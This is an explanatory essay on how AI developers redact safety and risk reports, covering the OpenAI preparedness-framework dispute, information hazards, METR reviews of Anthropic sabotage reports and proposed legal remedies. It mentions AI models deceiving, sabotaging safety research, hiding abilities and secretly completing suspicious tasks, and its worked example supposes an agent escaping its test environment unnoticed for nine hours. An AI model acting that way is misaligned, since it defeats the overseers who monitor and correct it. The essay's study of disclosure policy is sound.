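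The first public dispute over such a framework came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

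OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". According to the company, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

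Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed it nor updated it in time. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy in the new model, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

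What OpenAI had to disclose depends partly on whether the wording was ambiguous. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but a company that only explains what the old version meant doesn't have to. Ambiguity would also help OpenAI defend against a claim that it had made misleading statements about its compliance, because the rule against such statements has an exception for good faith. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

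OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, so this dispute isn't good evidence of concealment. Critics could compare the two documents and object, but they couldn't check OpenAI's judgement about autonomy nearly as well.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no decision seems to have become public since. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Legislators could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write them clearly, although some might respond by promising less.

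A company can also rewrite its standard openly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that in August Anthropic replaced some simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones. The threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz accepts this as the main threat but worries about ignoring other threats. Detailed definitions are easier for outsiders to check, but a result that falls outside them may no longer affect the company's conclusion, which would give it less reason to report the result.

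### Information hazards

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. The information doesn't have to be secret or complete. Three of his categories apply well to AI safety reports:

- A data hazard is specific information that someone could use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
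- An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points out which publicly available facts are the dangerous ones.

Suppose a developer finds that its model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The model's exact instructions are a data hazard, and the company should withhold them. The name of the laboratory technique may be an idea hazard. Even if every fact in the company's report is in a textbook, the report could create an attention hazard, because a would-be attacker could learn from it which problem to ask the model about. But the company could safely publish that the model gave meaningful help, and how often.

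Cyber findings differ from biological ones because engineers can fix software. A description of an unfixed flaw may help thousands of attackers, but very few once the vendor has repaired it and users have installed the update. Nobody can repair human biology in the same way, so some biological details may need to stay secret indefinitely. Any single period for withholding dangerous information would therefore be too long for most cyber findings or too short for some biological ones.

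Bostrom's full definition of an information hazard would make a poor legal test, because he was classifying every way true information can do harm. His categories include losing intellectual property to competitors and the harm a person or organisation suffers from embarrassment. A company that could redact any information hazard could therefore redact almost anything unflattering. An exemption should specify the harm and who would suffer it.

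### The case for confidentiality

Companies also need some confidentiality to investigate honestly. An engineer who expects the press to publish her notes will write fewer of them, and a company that must publish every alarming test result may run fewer tests. This is one reason Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise their reports. They also point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing.

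Aviation provides a precedent for protecting candour and some of the crew's privacy while still telling the public why an aircraft crashed. American law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the Board publishes the relevant parts of the transcript along with its findings.

Another reason is that facts that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. A company might name the software it uses in one report, give the location of its test servers in a second and describe the weaknesses of its monitoring in a third, and an attacker could combine them. The company's security staff are more likely to notice this risk than a judge or a state official.

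Secrecy also creates safety risks. Arnold and Llerena accept that information hazards are real, but note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers may have the same weakness and won't know to fix it if the details are withheld.

### What companies have redacted

METR has reviewed the redactions in at least two of Anthropic's risk reports. One was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions, which covered technical details of how the company filtered its training data, trained its models and compared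 model generations, as well as the status of its internal research.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found Anthropic's redactions reasonable. It agreed that the information was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive, and thought that publishing it would do little for safety or might reduce it. But some of the redacted details mattered to METR's conclusions, because they helped show that one model wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier one. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise those details, and the company did.

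Anthropic redacted five passages from its early 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, citing "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for one. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the four intellectual property labels appropriate, although one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. METR would have added "operational security" to the safety label. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but judged that none of the five would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

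These faults are small and don't suggest that Anthropic used safety as a pretext. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called the combination of marked redactions and an outside check a great way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information.

Redactions don't account for everything missing from the public version. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated check for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. It also said that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious task had methodological problems. Neither fact was in the risk report, though METR published both. The second fact made the model look slightly less dangerous, so omitting it can hardly have been a cover-up. METR didn't review whether the report should have included each piece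 of information that Anthropic shared privately.

Other companies' redactions are harder to judge. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what one of its reports on an OpenAI model left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of the assurances METR had requested. He wrote that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone.

In a later exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it was highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that several interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without mention. It also says METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve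 its relationships with the companies. METR's general approval is therefore evidence that the redactions were reasonable, but weaker evidence than approval from a reviewer the companies couldn't refuse.

### One report under two tests

Suppose a large developer is about to release a new model and is deciding which findings to publish in its transparency report. A loose test would let it withhold any finding whose publication could affect public safety in any way. A strict test would let it withhold a finding only if publication would foreseeably help someone cause death, injury or serious damage.

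| Finding in the draft | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved a problem that usually stops beginners from growing a dangerous virus | Cut the whole section | Cut the problem and its solution; publish that the model gave this kind of help |
| An agent left its test environment through an unfixed flaw in widely used software | Cut the escape | Withhold the flaw until the vendor fixes it; publish the escape |
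| The company took nine hours to notice | Cut, because attackers could learn that monitoring is slow | Publish, perhaps after a short delay |
| An outside tester advised postponing the release | Cut, because it could alarm the public | Publish |
| The company used an unusual method to filter its training data | Cut, because someone might study how to defeat it | Publish, unless the method is a trade secret or would help an attacker |

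Under the loose test, the public might learn only that the company had assessed biological and cyber risks and considered them acceptable. Under the strict test, they would learn that the model could help with dangerous biology, that an agent had escaped and that nobody noticed for nine hours, but not how to repeat any of it.

The nine-hour delay is the hardest case because an attacker could use it. But the company can improve its monitoring, which would make the old figure much less useful. If it releases the model without doing so, the public has even more reason to know about the delay.

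A strict safety test wouldn't be enough, because the company could cite another ground. It might call the nine-hour delay a matter of its own cybersecurity, or the tester's advice a trade secret. Intellectual property was the stated reason for four of the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report, so a narrower definition of public safety wouldn't have prevented most of them. Legislators would need to limit the other grounds too, for example by barring companies from using trade secrecy to hide that a model is dangerous.

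### Possible remedies

One proposal is to define the exemption by the same concrete harm as the duty to report, so that a company couldn't claim an event was too minor to report but too dangerous to describe. The exemption should cover the same kinds of harm but with a much lower threshold. If it used California's numbers, a company would have to publish instructions that could help someone kill 40 people, because only a risk to more than 50 would justify withholding them. The federal Freedom of Information Act is a useful model. Since 2016, it has generally let agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the law protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

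Giving regulators the full text would deal with most over-redaction, because they could compare it with the shorter public version. New York's first version and the EU's Code took this approach. To limit the security risk, regulators could read the most sensitive passages on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's records. Regulators would also need the power to order a company to restore a passage, which neither California's act nor New York's first version clearly gave them.

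Giving a reason for each cut takes little effort, and Anthropic already provides one in a footnote. But a label such as "public safety reasons" gives readers too little to check. A company could state what kind of information it removed, what harm it expects from publishing it and whether the passage affects the report's conclusions. For the virus finding above, it could write that it removed laboratory details that might help someone make a weapon, and that those details support its decision to add safeguards. This wouldn't reveal anything useful to an attacker.

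An independent reviewer can check those reasons, as METR did. METR's criteria would work well as a legal standard. They cover how much the company cut, whether its stated reasons are right, whether the cuts balance its legitimate interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affects any disagreement between the reviewer and the company. The reviewer would be more willing to object if the state chose and paid it. A reader commenting on METR's summary of its four-company report argued that in voluntary evaluations, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

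The last remedy is a time limit on secrecy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. AI companies could follow a similar schedule for software flaws their agents exploit. For biological details, a company could apply to renew the secrecy every few years and explain why the danger remains.

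California's act requires a company to keep the unredacted information for five years but does not require the company ever to publish it. After five years, the company may delete the only full copy.
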